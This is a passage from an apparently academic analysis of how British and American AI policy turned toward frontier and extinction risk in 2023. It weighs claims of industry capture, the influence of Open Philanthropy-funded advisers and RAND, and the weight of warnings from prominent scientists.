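On 4 May, Biden openly asked the executives for help, telling them "I hope you can educate us" about what they thought was most needed to protect society, according to MeriTalk's *White House Convenes Tech CEOs, Scolds on AI Responsibility*. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a paper on technology regulation, describes the problem with such requests: lawmakers who know they lack expertise turn to those who have it, in this field often dominant companies with a stake in the answer.

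ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* describes lobbyists advising members of Congress and their staff with slides and briefing papers. Lawmakers and lobbyists considered the lobbying campaign a success because Congress had not moved on any bill to regulate AI. One former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know far more than officials do.

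The British government learned how much it depended on the companies when it tried to test their models. In June 2023 Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" for research and safety purposes. Officials had negotiated that phrase with the companies without settling what it meant. It could mean handing over a model's weights, which would let testers examine its inner workings. It could also mean running the model on secure government computers, or merely giving officials a link for chatting with a model on the company's own machines.

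The government asked for the weights, but according to TIME, the companies would not consider it. The weights were their most valuable property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft. If one government got the weights, others, including undemocratic ones, would ask for the same. Officials then realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake.

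They still worried that company staff could watch the tests. Some researchers feared that a developer who saw the questions could adjust a model to hide unsafe behaviour. The two sides agreed that the companies would keep no logs of the tests and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers would not type in classified information. They would test whether a model could help someone work with a dangerous virus by asking about a harmless one, since the same advice on designing experiments would apply to both.

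TIME calls the episode "an early lesson in where the real power lay". No British law could compel the companies to hand anything over, and officials decided that staying on good terms with them mattered more than winning the argument. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the British institute, told the magazine that such a relationship was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". He also said that some of the experiments needed to be more confident in a model's safety could, for now, only be done inside the companies.

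The companies clearly had power over how Britain carried out its new policy, but the dispute does not show that they started that policy. Sunak had already decided to test models for extreme dangers before the dispute began, and his officials opened by demanding the industry's most valuable property, which was more than the companies wanted to give. A government that was simply doing the industry's bidding would be unlikely to start with that demand.

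Critics can answer that the focus on frontier models created the dependence. A regulator who suspects a bank of offering worse loans to black customers can examine the bank's decisions without help from the developer of its software. But a regulator who wants to know whether an unreleased model could help to make a weapon needs access to the model, which only its developer can provide. The AI Now Institute makes a similar point about the safety institutes, whose testing standards were often set by or with companies. This is a serious objection to the policy, but it does not fully explain the policy's origin, because the companies could have benefited from the focus on frontier risk without causing it.

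### Did the companies want licences?

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems, with authority to "take that license away". Many people took this as proof that OpenAI wanted to shut out competitors. The lawyers, audits and tests needed for a licence cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. OpenAI could pay these costs with its $13 billion of investment from Microsoft, while a start-up or a group of volunteers publishing free models might have to give up. Participants in the British government's events before the summit warned that the cost of complying with complex rules could favour technology giants, and that Britain risked becoming "a place of regulatory capture".

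The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, applies the "Bootleggers and Baptists" theory to the AI debate. In the American South, Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, benefited because the legal shops had to close. In the AI debate, people who sincerely fear AI are the Baptists, and companies that would profit from strict rules are the bootleggers. The theory explains how honest campaigners can serve a commercial interest, although funding ties between AI companies and effective altruism make the two groups harder to separate.

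There are several reasons to doubt that the companies wanted this kind of barrier. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which itself opposes a central AI regulator, observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades. Only three of the 17 interviews in Wei and colleagues' study mentioned using AI policy against competitors, and in two of them the experts were sceptical. One said that AI companies had not yet built businesses worth protecting. Another thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a single model could cost a billion dollars, which already kept most competitors out.

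Neither government introduced licences, so if the leading companies wanted them in order to block competitors, they failed. The other charge, that the companies wanted weak rules, fits the outcome much better. But a government that the companies had not captured could also have chosen voluntary promises. Biden lacked the votes for a new law, and British ministers had ruled out early legislation before Sunak met the executives.

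### Companies on the other side

The industry was divided over extreme risk. Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm, announced in 2023 that it would fund political candidates who opposed what it called misguided regulation. One person Wei and colleagues interviewed said that many elected officials took this to mean that the firm opposed any rules for general-purpose AI. Another described executives who dismissed worried experts as old and out of touch, and who claimed that anyone who really built AI systems would know not to fear them.

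Some of these opponents made the charge of capture themselves. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of such accusations when they appear to serve the accuser's interests, citing statements by the investor Marc Andreessen and by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. Meta was giving away the weights of its models, and licences would have threatened that strategy. The accusation could be true despite a business motive, but companies with money at stake were on both sides of the argument, and the industry had no single message for ministers.

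In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what companies and their allies say. They read 100 news articles, many from the months around the first three AI summits, and marked 249 instances of what they considered capture. They also identified 11 recurring arguments used to justify capture, none of them about catastrophe. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires not falling behind.

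This slightly weakens the view that companies typically worked by frightening governments. Birhane and colleagues were looking for arguments that excuse capture, so they may have overlooked warnings of doom. Judgements of this kind are also difficult. The two readers of each article chose exactly the same set of mechanisms in only 21 cases out of 100 before discussing their differences. Birhane and colleagues also say that their results cannot show whether any of these tactics changed a policy.

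### The companies' later opposition to binding rules

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required the largest developers to document and review the safety of a narrow class of very advanced models. Organisations worried about catastrophic risk supported it, and much of the technology industry fought it. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic did too at first, but later wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain. Eight Democratic members of Congress warned of harm to California's economy, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

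The AI Now Institute argues that this showed the companies' earlier statements to be hollow. It points out that Altman told Congress regulation was "essential" and fifteen months later was lobbying against what the institute calls a minor safety provision. The documents from Brussels strengthen this reading, because they show that OpenAI was also resisting binding duties before 2023. Wei and colleagues also report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. On this view, executives called for rules in 2023 because doing so made them look responsible and they did not expect to face any soon.

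On a more charitable reading, the executives meant what they said but disliked this bill. Altman had asked Congress for an agency, and a company can want national rules while opposing those of a single state. By 2024 competition had grown fiercer and the political mood had turned against regulation, so companies had more to lose by supporting rules. One expert told Wei and colleagues that some companies may sincerely favour regulation but have their positions distorted by others with more selfish aims. Anthropic's hesitant letter fits this reading better than OpenAI's opposition does.

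The companies' actions in 2024 are only indirect evidence of what they believed in 2023. Whether they were sincere also matters less for explaining the 2023 turn than the dispute about their sincerity suggests, because an insincere warning can persuade a minister as well as a sincere one. The fight over SB 1047 is more useful for judging what the companies wanted. If OpenAI had wanted to burden anyone trying to catch up with it, a bill that placed duties on every developer of very advanced models should have appealed to it. Its opposition suggests that it preferred light rules to a barrier against competitors. Many of the people who feared catastrophe were also on the opposite side from most of the industry, which would be strange if that fear had been mainly the industry's invention.

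## The case that AI safety advisers and their funders steered it

The people who feared an AI catastrophe had their own think tanks, research groups and wealthy donors. Two Politico articles in 2023 described how this network had reached the centre of the British and American governments. Laurie Clarke's *How Silicon Valley Doomers Are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans* appeared in September, and Brendan Bordelon's *How a Billionaire-Backed Network of AI Advisers Took Over Washington* appeared in October.

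This explanation is attractive because it addresses why officials who had just encountered a chatbot began to worry about bioweapons and loss of control, which ChatGPT's release alone does not explain. For years, donors linked to effective altruism had paid people to study catastrophic risk from AI when few others would. When ministers wanted specialists in 2023, many of those available had worked for groups these donors funded and had proposals ready. They could also recommend like-minded colleagues, so a government could end up hearing mostly one view of AI even if nobody had planned it.

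The largest donor was Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. The foundation committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Some critics therefore treat the donors and the companies as a single lobby, although the two mostly took opposite sides in the later fight over California's SB 1047.

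### The people around Sunak's taskforce

Clarke linked Sunak's change of direction to the people he chose to carry it out. Ian Hogarth, who became chair of the taskforce in June, was a technology investor with a stake in Anthropic. In April he had argued in a Financial Times essay that the race to "God-like AI" had to slow down. Matt Clifford, one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, chaired ARIA, a government research funding agency, and had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in start-ups.

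In the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), published on 7 September, Hogarth named six outside partners. ARC Evals, the team at the Alignment Research Center that tests models for dangerous abilities, would assess risks "just beyond the frontier" before the summit. Redwood Research, a safety laboratory in California, and RAND, an American think tank, would help. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group, would put the taskforce in touch with other scientists. All four had received money from Open Philanthropy or from donors close to it. The other two were Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, and the Collective Intelligence Project, whose founders joined on secondment to design tests of how models affect society.

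A grant doesn't always mean a close relationship. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $1,866,559 in October 2023, following an earlier grant in April, but called the new payment an "exit grant", intended to cover about a year's running costs. The foundation was therefore ending its support at about the time the British government took the center on as a partner.

A British campaign group, The Citizens, went further than Clarke in a dossier it published before the summit, calling the taskforce "riddled with conflicts of interest". The dossier lists five grants, totalling about $2.3 million, to David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher who was helping to plan the taskforce's research. Open Philanthropy gave $1.25 million of that. Paul Christiano, a member of the taskforce's advisory board and a co-founder of the Alignment Research Center, was working at OpenAI and was a technical adviser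 to Open Philanthropy when Open Philanthropy made its $30 million grant to OpenAI.

But the dossier is selective. Two of its four profiles, of Clifford and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, are mainly about money from Google and DeepMind's founders, which has little to do with effective altruism. It also profiles only three of the advisory board's seven initial members. Three of the other four were national security officials (the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency; a deputy national security adviser; and the chief scientific adviser for national security), and the fourth was a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges.

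The taskforce drew on a wider range of people as it grew. By the end of October it had 11 partners, according to *Frontier AI Taskforce*, Hogarth's second progress report. *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, a summary by the British trade association techUK, includes Faculty and Advai, two British AI companies, and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. In the seven weeks to the end of October, the taskforce also recruited Jade Leung, a governance specialist from OpenAI, and Rumman Chowdhury, an expert in testing models for social harms.

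### Think tanks and a paper for No 10

Think tanks gave the AI safety community another route into Whitehall. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) had earlier been seconded to the Cabinet Office. Jess Whittlestone moved from research posts at Cambridge to run AI policy at CLTR, the think tank on extreme risks. Anderljung led the 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, which he wrote with Whittlestone and others, including employees of the leading AI companies.

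The paper defined frontier AI as highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. It proposed that governments set safety standards for such models, require developers to register and report on them, and enforce the standards, possibly through licences. Its argument reached No 10 in a presentation. In August, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023), including Whittlestone, wrote another briefing paper for CLTR and a security centre at the Alan Turing Institute, again to inform the government's approach.

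The government had already written of "frontier systems" when it announced the summit on 7 June, and this paper came out only in July, which makes it harder to trace the word "frontier" in the taskforce's new name to the paper. Ministers may have picked up the term from a draft or from talking to the researchers, but they could also have heard it from the companies. The presentation to No 10 could have helped to create the summit only if it took place before Sunak's announcement, though a later presentation could still have helped to shape it.

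James Phillips, a neuroscientist who advised on science and technology in Downing Street under Boris Johnson, warned colleagues there about advanced AI before Sunak became prime minister. His warnings may have prepared some officials to take the danger seriously when ChatGPT arrived. But he had about as much access as an adviser can hope for, and Johnson's government still published its July 2022 policy telling regulators not to focus on hypothetical risks.

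### Fellows in Washington

Bordelon's October investigation was about who paid the staff advising American politicians. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a non-profit can pay the salary of someone working temporarily in a government office. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a small Washington non-profit, uses this arrangement to place people with technical knowledge in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

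Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, explained how the scheme works in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks in how policy is made, then talk to offices that might want them. If both sides agree, Horizon pays for a year or two of full-time work. The base salary was $105,000 for most fellows and $70,000 for recent graduates, far less than AI companies pay.

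Bordelon found that Open Philanthropy's money funded the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows. According to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), a Fortune newsletter summarising his findings, three of them worked with Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the senators closest to majority leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation. Another had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two congressional committees involved in writing AI rules. Critics told Bordelon that the network was directing Congress towards long-term dangers, and so away from rules that would constrain technology companies sooner.

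Open Philanthropy started the fellowship before Horizon became a separate organisation. Its call for applicants invited people to work on "high-priority emerging technologies, especially AI and biotechnology", and it expected placements to begin in early or mid-2022. The fellows therefore arrived before ChatGPT was released. This supports the explanation, because people already in an office can influence how it responds to a surprise.

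The first cohort was small, however, and few of its members were close to the decisions that mattered in 2023. Open Philanthropy lists 15 fellows for 2022, at a total cost of $2,869,940. Ten went to think tanks, universities and other organisations outside government. Of the five who went to federal offices, one joined the health department and helped run a programme of free Covid tests and masks. None went to the White House, although some may have moved to other offices in their second year.

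The larger group that Bordelon described was strongest in Congress, which passed no major AI law in 2023. The American turn to frontier AI risk came from the White House. If paid staff had been enough to redirect policy, Congress should have moved first. Fellows may still have influenced what senators asked at hearings and which experts they invited.

### RAND and the executive order

There is better evidence of influence by RAND, which has advised the American government since the early Cold War. Its president, Jason Matheny, had long-standing ties to effective altruism. He founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of the center's funding. According to his official RAND biography, *Jason Matheny* (2023), he then held senior technology posts in Biden's White House from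 March 2021 to June 2022 and became head of RAND the following month.

While in the White House, Matheny hired Ben Buchanan, a CSET colleague, to help with AI policy. The Washington Examiner obtained documents showing that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and that the federal government reimbursed the university. Buchanan was the White House's special adviser on AI when Biden signed the executive order in October 2023. Few others with links to this network were near the centre of government both before and during the turn.

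Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023. The first gift, of $5.5 million, was for Matheny to spend at his discretion, and he used it to start a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. Open Philanthropy said that it had been impressed by his earlier work, including his time in the White House. The second gift, of $10.5 million, came in October, the month of the order, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation*. The order was almost finished by then, so the second gift can hardly have paid for the research behind it, but the first might have.

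In December 2023 Bordelon reported in a second Politico investigation, *Think Tank Tied to Tech Billionaires Played Key Role in Biden's AI Order*, that RAND had helped to write the order. Senator Ted Cruz (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, later repeated the charge in a letter to Matheny. Citing Bordelon, he wrote that a senior RAND scientist and others had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked especially on Section 4, which covers safety and security and includes the duty to report large training runs.

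RAND has described its role more modestly:

- Days before Biden signed the order, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", as the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports.
- Cruz's letter notes that a RAND spokesperson spoke only of initial recommendations for some of the provisions.
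- RAND later told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order.

These statements do not necessarily conflict, since Matheny's staff could have supplied drafts without him. It is also not unusual for a White House to ask a think tank for text. But if Bordelon's account is right, people from an organization that Open Philanthropy funded wrote some of the order's text on catastrophic risk, which would be more direct evidence of influence than a grant or a job.

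Cruz also compared the order with six policy recommendations that Jeff Alstott, who runs a technology and security centre at RAND, made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. Cruz says that all six appeared in the order less than six weeks later. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the White House had been working on the order for some time by the time Alstott testified, and he may have been recommending measures he already knew were likely. Other people had also proposed similar measures. The British white paper had suggested reporting requirements for large models in March, and nobody has credited RAND with that.

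The letter also has a political purpose. Cruz presents the order as a plan to control speech, and calls Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the AI companies, which it was not. He raises a real conflict of interest, though he describes it as still current in September 2024. Anthropic announced in September 2023 that Matheny was a trustee of the body that helps oversee it. Landau-Taylor (2025) says in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay hostile to the safety movement, that Matheny stepped down some months later to avoid such conflicts with RAND's policy work. Matheny was therefore probably still a trustee when Biden signed the order, which placed duties on Anthropic and its competitors.

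### What the accused say

The British government disputed the claim that effective altruists were driving its policy. In his progress report, Hogarth said it was hiring safety researchers because, without its own expertise, the state risked "AI companies marking their own homework". The government needed people who knew how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and in 2023 a large share of those outside the companies belonged to the safety community. Hiring them doesn't prove that ministers shared their philosophy. According to TIME, Whittlestone was aware that many people in AI safety work in industry and are open to conflicts of interest.

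Open Philanthropy denied that it was serving AI companies, but it did not deny trying to affect policy. In a later review of its work, it wrote that its grantees had "contributed to" the British summit and the American executive order. A foundation has reason to describe its grants as successful, and "contributed to" could mean anything from drafting a clause to attending a meeting. Still, the statement shows that the foundation wanted this kind of influence and believed its grantees had some.

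Horizon says it takes no policy positions and does not screen applicants for ideology. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off" and that fellows and their hosts decided what to work on. Horizon refuses money from donors who seem to want particular policies. When asked about fellows who came from AI companies, Zwetsloot said some former employees were among the companies' sharper critics. The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows placed with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. Some fellows have published essays against the idea of an AI apocalypse.

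A donor can still affect policy without giving instructions. Open Philanthropy paid for experts in AI and biosecurity but not in housing discrimination or labour law, which made the first group easier for a senator to hire. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, considers it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest. Horizon's defence is that offices choose their own fellows, and an office that wants help with AI will naturally choose someone who knows about it. Both points seem right to me as descriptions of the scheme, but we can't tell from either whether any politician changed his mind.

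Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on existential risk who belongs to the community himself, replied that his side had got no better at persuading people but that circumstances had changed. Campaigners usually have reason to claim success, which gives his account some credibility, although a member of a network accused of secret influence also has reason to play that influence down. If he is right, persuasion cannot explain why the governments turned in 2023, because the community was no more persuasive then than before.

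The community's resources had grown, however. CSET opened in 2019, the first fellows reached Washington in 2022, and RAND's new programmes began in 2023. By then, more of the people making the arguments worked in or near government, even if the arguments were no more persuasive than before.

### Who was there before the turn

Advisers who arrived after a government had decided to act cannot have caused that decision by holding their posts, but they may have shaped what followed. Similarly, a homeowner calls a plumber because the kitchen has flooded, and the plumber then has a large say in which pipes the owner replaces.

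| Person | Position | When they took it up |
|---|---|---|
| James Phillips | Science adviser in Downing Street | Under Boris Johnson |
| Jason Matheny | White House technology posts, then head of RAND | March 2021, then July 2022 |
| Ben Buchanan | White House AI policy | Between March 2021 and June 2022 |
| First 15 fellows | Five in federal offices, ten elsewhere | From 2022 |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Researcher in the British science department | April 2023 |
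| Matt Clifford | Adviser on the taskforce, then summit representative | By early June 2023, then that summer |
| Ian Hogarth | Chair of the taskforce | June 2023, after the summit announcement |
| Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano, David Krueger | Advisers and researcher for the taskforce | Announced September 2023 |
| Jade Leung | Taskforce staff | September or October 2023 |

Christiano later moved to the American AI Safety Institute as well. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* treats his appointment as a sign of the movement's power, but the institute was a result of the government's turn to frontier AI risk, so his job there cannot have caused that turn.

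In London, most of the people whom critics name took up their posts after Sunak had announced the summit. When Hogarth arrived in June, the science department had about 1,500 civil servants and one specialist in frontier AI, Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join in April at Donelan's invitation. It is hard to call the appointment of one doctoral student a takeover, but one well-informed person can have great influence in a department where nobody else knows the subject. Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar had "materially influenced many of the bold efforts" Britain was making on frontier AI safety, though he was praising a colleague in a document meant to attract recruits and did not say which decisions Rajkumar had changed.

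Official posts are also an incomplete guide to influence. Hogarth's essay appeared in April, so ministers could have read it before they met him as chair. The date of his appointment is consistent with two explanations. Ministers may have chosen him because they already agreed with the essay, in which case the appointment shows what they believed by June. Or the essay may have changed their minds, in which case he influenced the turn before he had an official role.

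In Washington, by contrast, Matheny and Buchanan were in the White House well before ChatGPT, so the American version of the explanation passes its hoop test. Yet the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in October 2022, dealt mainly with present harms rather than catastrophe. GovAI, one of the AI safety community's best-known think tanks, had sent comments to American agencies by 2022 but had no permanent staff in Washington until recently (GovAI 2026).

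The network of advisers and funders was in place earlier in Washington, but the British government adopted the narrower focus on extreme risks, which is hard to explain if advisers were the main cause. Their influence could better explain the one binding duty that either government imposed, because it appears in the section of the American executive order on which RAND reportedly worked.

### What would show that an adviser changed a decision

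Advisers influenced a government only if it did something it would not have done without their advice. Grants, friendships and past jobs show that someone could give advice, and perhaps what the advice would have been, but not that anyone followed it. The Washington Examiner, though critical in its reporting, accepts that Buchanan's and Matheny's ties to CSET do not mean that its donors dictated their opinions, since donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan told the paper that in the White House he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

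For Britain, the most useful further evidence would be a dated note from the weeks before 7 June in which an adviser proposed a summit on extreme risks to a prime minister who had been planning something else. Testimony from an official who had argued against the frontier focus and lost would also help. For the United States, historians would need to compare RAND's drafts with the White House's earlier versions. If the reporting duty first appeared in a RAND draft, and White House staff had not asked for anything like it, that would be strong evidence that RAND changed the order. If the staff had already settled on the duty and wanted help with technical wording, RAND would still have contributed, but much less. Cruz asked Matheny to explain RAND's role in detail and to name everyone who had worked on the order.

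Comparing Senate offices might also show whether fellows changed minds. If they did, concern about extreme risks should have grown more among senators who hosted fellows than among similar senators who did not. But offices choose their fellows, so a senator already worried about AI would be more likely to take one. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, counts more than 50 placements in its favourable assessment, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, but finds it too early to judge confidently even the effect on fellows' careers. The fellows' effect on legislation would be even harder to measure.

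The claim is now also used as a political attack. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", and that critics call the attacks a distraction from growing public concern. Accusers who want lighter rules have reason to overstate what the advisers achieved, because doing so makes worry about AI look like the work of a few donors. The donors have reason to overstate it too, because it makes their grants look effective.

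The policies offer a rougher test of the advisers' influence, because advisers and politicians did not want all the same things. *Frontier AI Regulation* called for standards, reporting and some means of enforcement. Biden adopted reporting, and both governments paid for testing, which cost little and offended few people. Neither government required licences or took the power to stop a dangerous model's release. The safety community's proposals went through when they suited leaders who wanted to act quickly without a new law, but not when they would have required parliamentary time or a fight with industry.

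## The case that scientists' warnings persuaded leaders

Belfield may be right that the AI safety community had got no better at arguing its case, but by the spring of 2023 far more famous people were arguing it too. Several of the scientists who had built modern AI began to say publicly that it might kill everyone. Ministers could not dismiss them as easily as a think tank's briefing paper.

Few ministers can judge whether a language model's successors might escape human control, but they can notice when experts are frightened and ask what those experts stand to gain. People expect an inventor to praise his invention, so they take his warnings more seriously than a rival's. Sunak reasoned this way in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), given on 26 October. He conceded that some experts thought humanity would never lose control of AI, but said that when "the biggest developers of this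 technology themselves warn of these risks", leaders had a responsibility to act.

This reasoning applies better to a scientist who left a senior job before speaking than to the chief executive of an AI company. If critics are right that frightening talk helps AI companies attract money and influence, a chief executive who warns of extinction is not speaking against his interests.

### Four warnings in ten weeks

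The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, dated its open letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. It also called for new regulators, tracking of very capable systems and large pools of computing power, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research. By 5 May, 27,565 people had signed it, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Yoshua Bengio, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI.

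Ian Hogarth signed the letter and then went further in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, his Financial Times essay of 13 April. He urged governments to take control of access to the most advanced computing hardware during 2023, and to question AI executives under oath, with independent experts cross-examining them. He also described a scheme called the Island, under which researchers could try to build "God-like AI" only inside one highly secure facility, and nobody could sell the results until they were provably safe. Hogarth expected the race to continue anyway, and thought it would probably take a catastrophe to wake governments up. No such catastrophe had occurred when the British government put him in charge of its taskforce about two months later.

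Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies systems such as ChatGPT, announced on 1 May that he had left Google after a decade there. The New York Times implied that he had left to criticise the company. Hinton corrected this in a tweet, reproduced in Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023), saying he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which had "acted very responsibly". Brown reported for MIT's business school that Hinton, who was 75, told an audience at the university that his age was also part of the reason. Hinton had no policy to propose. In *The godfather of AI warns of AI possibly outperforming humans*, a radio report by Allyn (2023), he said that politicians needed to think "now" about what to do, but Fortune (2023) quotes him as doubting that there was a solution.

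On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, then partly funded by Open Philanthropy, published the shortest of the four warnings, the *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single 22-word sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". The organisers wanted to show worried experts and the public how many others shared their concern. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did Bill Gates, several scientists at Chinese institutions, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some signatures on the pause letter had turned out to be fake, but this time the organisers confirmed each one by email or personal contact, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

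The chief executives could sign the May statement without changing anything they did, whereas a pause would have stopped their most important work. The two governments were similarly selective, and neither imposed a moratorium or built anything like the Island. Biden's reporting duty resembles the tracking that the pause letter's signatories wanted, but British ministers had suggested something similar in the same month as the letter. Sunak chose to quote the May statement, which proposed no policy.

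### Sunak's use of the warnings

Sunak responded to the extinction statement almost at once. He shared it on Twitter and wrote, "The government is looking very carefully at this", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. He told broadcasters that people would be concerned by such reports and that he wanted them to be reassured. Any prime minister might have said this about any alarming headline, so it is weak evidence that the statement persuaded him.

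He went further on 12 June. "The very pioneers of AI are warning us," he said in *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), about dangers that ranged from damage to "our values and freedoms" to "the most extreme risks of all". He added "that's why leading on AI also means leading on AI safety". Taken literally, this supports the explanation directly, because the prime minister gives the scientists' warnings as his reason. But he had announced the summit five days earlier, and most of the speech was about making Britain the best country in the world for technology businesses. A leader who wanted a summit for other reasons would also have cited the most prominent scientists he could.

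He was more guarded when someone asked him that day whether he believed in an existential risk. According to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*, he mentioned jobs and misuse, and then "very significant risks that some would call existential", without saying that he shared that view. In October he quoted the extinction statement in full and argued that the consequences would be so serious that even an uncertain and unlikely risk deserved action. On that reasoning, the scientists only had to convince Sunak that they might be right, because £100 million for a taskforce is a small sum to spend against even a slight chance of extinction.

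### Meetings with the scientists

Private persuasion usually leaves some trace, such as a meeting or a request for advice. Most of the known contacts between the three most famous scientists and the two governments came too late to have started the governments' turn to frontier AI risk.

Hinton is a partial exception. *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked* (Royle, 2023), published in Fortune on 4 May, reports his claim that the White House had sought his advice since he left Google. This is Hinton's own account, and it doesn't establish that a meeting took place or that anyone acted on what he said. But the request came within days of his departure and almost six months before Biden signed the executive order, so officials had time to use any advice he gave.

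Russell gave written testimony for a Senate hearing on 25 July, which his research centre published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023). He told the senators that he had spent a decade on how people could keep power, "forever", over entities more powerful than themselves. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records his appearance before a House of Lords inquiry into large language models on 19 September. By then Sunak had announced his summit and seven companies had made their promises to the White House. Russell had previously advised both Downing Street and the White House without getting what he wanted. In The Independent's *AI pioneer warns UK is failing to protect against ‘existential threat’*, he complained that ministers favoured a light touch even though civil servants had warned them of an existential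 threat.

Bengio's role in Britain grew after the government had changed course. He joined the taskforce's advisory board, which the government announced in September. In October Sunak proposed a global panel of experts, inspired by the United Nations panel on climate change. Bengio later chaired the international scientific report on AI safety that Ritchie and colleagues describe.

The signatories Sunak met before he announced the summit were company executives. According to TIME, he asked Altman, Hassabis and Amodei at their Downing Street meeting in May why they had signed the extinction statement, which is puzzling because the center had not yet published it. If the account is broadly right, the warning gave him a reason to raise dangers his visitors had not expected to discuss, and he heard it explained by the heads of the three leading companies. That makes the scientists' influence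 hard to separate from the industry's.

The specialists who gained influence in 2023 mostly studied extreme risks, and ministers did not defer to experts in general. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* reports that, as the summit approached, the government dismissed eight advisers who had once been expected to hold public bodies to account for their use of algorithms.

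### Newspapers and the order of influence

Scientists can also reach ministers through the newspapers, without meeting them. But a minister who reads about AI every morning may be responding to a surge in coverage that began with ChatGPT. In that case, Hinton and the others were only the most quotable people in coverage they hadn't started.

Bruinsma and colleagues looked at who was leading this kind of debate in Sweden. They found 318 opinion pieces from between January 2000 and October 2023 that mentioned AI, and kept the 74 that were really about AI. Three academics divided these up and judged whether each piece's main argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term or existential risk, or no risk. Academics wrote 31 of the 74 pieces, about twice as many as politicians. Academics also wrote eight of the 11 pieces on long-term risk and helped to write two more, while politicians wrote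 none.

Scholars therefore wrote almost all of the warnings about extinction, yet the Swedish government's work on AI concentrated on education, democracy and the media. Prominent academics can evidently publish many warnings in the opinion pages without persuading a government to act. Sweden is only loosely comparable with Britain, however, because most of the Swedish pieces about risk concerned short-term problems. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 long-term pieces, and no computer scientist wrote any, so a Swedish minister would not have seen the country's own AI specialists warning about long-term risks.

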